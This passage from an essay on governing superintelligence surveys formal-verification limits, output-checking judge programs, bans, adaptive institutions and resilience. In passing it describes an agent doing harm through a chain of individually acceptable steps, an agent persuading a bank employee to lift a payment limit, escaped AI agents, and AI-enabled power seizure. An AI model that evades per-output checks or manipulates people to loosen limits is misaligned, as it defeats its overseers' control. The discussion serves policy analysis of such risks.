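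The proof is correct, but it shows only that no single method can check every possible program for harm. Someone could still prove that a particular program is harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as they can before they stop. When they wrote, nobody knew whether about 40 programs with five internal states would ever stop. In 2024 an online group settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, although the general problem remains undecidable.

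Engineers can choose to build systems that somebody can check. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggests making AI from components with proven properties and forcing it to stop after a fixed number of steps. A separate program, the judge, would examine every output and replace any it rejected with a safe default, however the model behaved. But this guarantee covers one output at a time. An agent that acts in a loop could do harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable, so the whole loop needs its own limit and judge.

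The judge is also the hardest part to write because, like a proof checker, it needs an exact statement of what to look for. Nobody has an exact definition of an unfair loan.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. They doubt that a superintelligence restricted this way could still help with epidemics or poverty. This seems too pessimistic, because a government can restrict what a system does without restricting how it thinks. The program that enforces a bank's payment limit can be short and provably correct even if nobody understands the agent that requests the payments. But that program would not stop the agent from persuading a bank employee to raise the limit.

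Gumbau Mezquita (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He argues that no algorithm can determine, for every system that rewrites itself, whether it will still be safe after its next change. A second AI system can't solve this by supervising the first, because someone would have to verify the supervisor too. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing can remain certified as safe.

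This gives regulators a good argument against permanent approval. His results still allow someone to verify one fixed version in principle, though the computation might be impossibly long. A law could forbid a deployed system to modify itself without a new check. Such a law would be much harder to enforce inside a developer that uses AI to build the next model every few months.

Practical obstacles arise well before theoretical ones. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) explains that a safety guarantee needs a model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows the system meets that standard. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current methods can't provide strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. A law that required mathematical proof of safety today would effectively ban these systems.

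### Prohibition until there is agreement on safety

Some people want rules in place before superintelligent systems exist. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

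The idea has reached legislatures. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on bills in the United States and Britain. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), more than 70 British MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government replied that this was not the right approach.

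A ban deals with Collingridge's dilemma better than any other policy. Its supporters need only accept that superintelligence might be catastrophic and irreversible, without predicting what it would do. A ban would also take effect before anyone depended on the technology. A government could lift an unnecessary ban, but it might be impossible to undo the release of a dangerous superintelligence.

The main objection to a ban is that legislators have to define what they are banning. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the American bill's own sponsors describe AI already in use as having the traits the bill would prohibit. A narrower definition might apply only after somebody had built the system. Supporters could define the ban by training compute, as MIRI does, but would then have to keep lowering the limit. The condition for lifting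 a ban, that scientists agree superintelligence is safe, is also vague. If they never agreed, a temporary ban would become permanent, and people would lose whatever cures and wealth superintelligence might have brought.

### Institutions that can adapt

In *AI: Why We Can't Stop (but Must Steer)*, written for the Heritage Foundation, Upadhyaya (2026) argues that economic and military incentives are too strong for anyone to halt AI. Upadhyaya wants the United States and India to agree, while governments still have leverage, on capability thresholds that trigger stricter testing. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) similarly wants governments to correct problems before they become embedded in infrastructure and in how organisations work.

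The best argument for adaptable institutions is that they would be useful under almost any forecast. A well-staffed testing agency can respond to AI agents in 2027 and to superintelligence whenever it comes, and it would still be useful if superintelligence never came. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of Collingridge's dilemma, which are to make regulation flexible and to study early on how a technology might develop and which rules people would accept.

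A flexible institution still has to act fast enough, and CAISI's turnover and the EU's delays show how hard that is. An agency that can change its rules quickly can also weaken them quickly when a president or a large company asks. Legislators could reduce this danger by letting the agency tighten a safety rule immediately but requiring public notice and a delay before it loosens one.

### Questions that can wait for better AI

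If developers build a superintelligence that does what people want, it could presumably write better rules than today's officials. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. Nanotechnology will probably arrive late in an intelligence explosion, so they see limited value in preparing rules for it now, although they think a few people should develop the expertise.

Other problems will arrive before AI can help solve them. A small group could seize power with AI far less capable than a superintelligence, and the group would then control the later systems that might have stopped it. Some decisions also set lasting precedents. The last major agreement on outer space has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years, and countries are now working out norms for autonomous weapons. Training people and negotiating treaties can take years even with excellent AI advice.

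Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose that a fifth of the world's resources would give the United States or China half of everything it wants. Each country would then prefer a guaranteed fifth to a 20% chance of controlling everything, which is worth only 20% of what it wants. Both would gain from a promise that the winner will share. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to make the promise.

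That example also shows the weakness of the approach. The winner would have to keep its promise when the loser could no longer enforce it, so the two countries would need some way to bind themselves in advance. Settling questions early also runs into Collingridge's first problem, because a rule that lasts for 60 years could do great harm if the people who wrote it misunderstood the technology. Early agreements should therefore probably concentrate on preventing irreversible acts, such as a seizure of power, and leave the division of benefits open to revision. But if alignment fails, the questions left for later will never get a good answer.

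### Resilience and the pace of adoption

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to improve quickly but society to change only as fast as people and organisations can. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They want governments to ask which of these delays protect people and which they could safely shorten. They also report that expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced in their first tests of open-ended work.

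They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't rely on keeping AI out of the wrong hands. They want a range of defences and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover. Resilience is attractive because it doesn't depend on a forecast or on a developer's honesty. The recovery measures that the Bank of England is considering, for example, would help against criminals, foreign armies and escaped AI agents alike.

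The argument from slow adoption has two gaps. First, organisations may adopt AI faster than they learn to use it safely. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) say in *Load-Bearing* that this is already happening in America's critical infrastructure. Second, a developer that uses AI to speed up its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to change. Recovery also depends on enough of society surviving to carry it out. A hospital can keep paper records in case its computers fail, but they would be little use in a pandemic that an AI system had helped to design.

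### Critics of the whole idea

Other writers think that superintelligence is the wrong subject for policy. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) asked whether the idea was diverting attention from existing problems, justifying expensive policies and excluding people from the debate. He also doubted that more data and computing power would keep producing large improvements. Later progress has weakened that doubt, but the secrecy of the American review framework shows that his question about exclusion is still relevant.

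O'Sullivan (2025) goes further in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, arguing that talk of future catastrophe lets executives present themselves as humanity's guardians and draws attention away from warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance and civilians targeted by automated weapons. This may explain some of what executives say, but it doesn't explain the campaign for a ban, whose supporters want to stop those executives' main project.

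The critics' best evidence is that the EU AI Act's powers over the most advanced models came into force before its protections for loan and job applicants. Legislators didn't have to choose between the two, because both need many of the same tools. For example, an agency that records which model version made each decision can use those records to correct a wrongly refused benefit and to investigate an AI agent that has started to misbehave.
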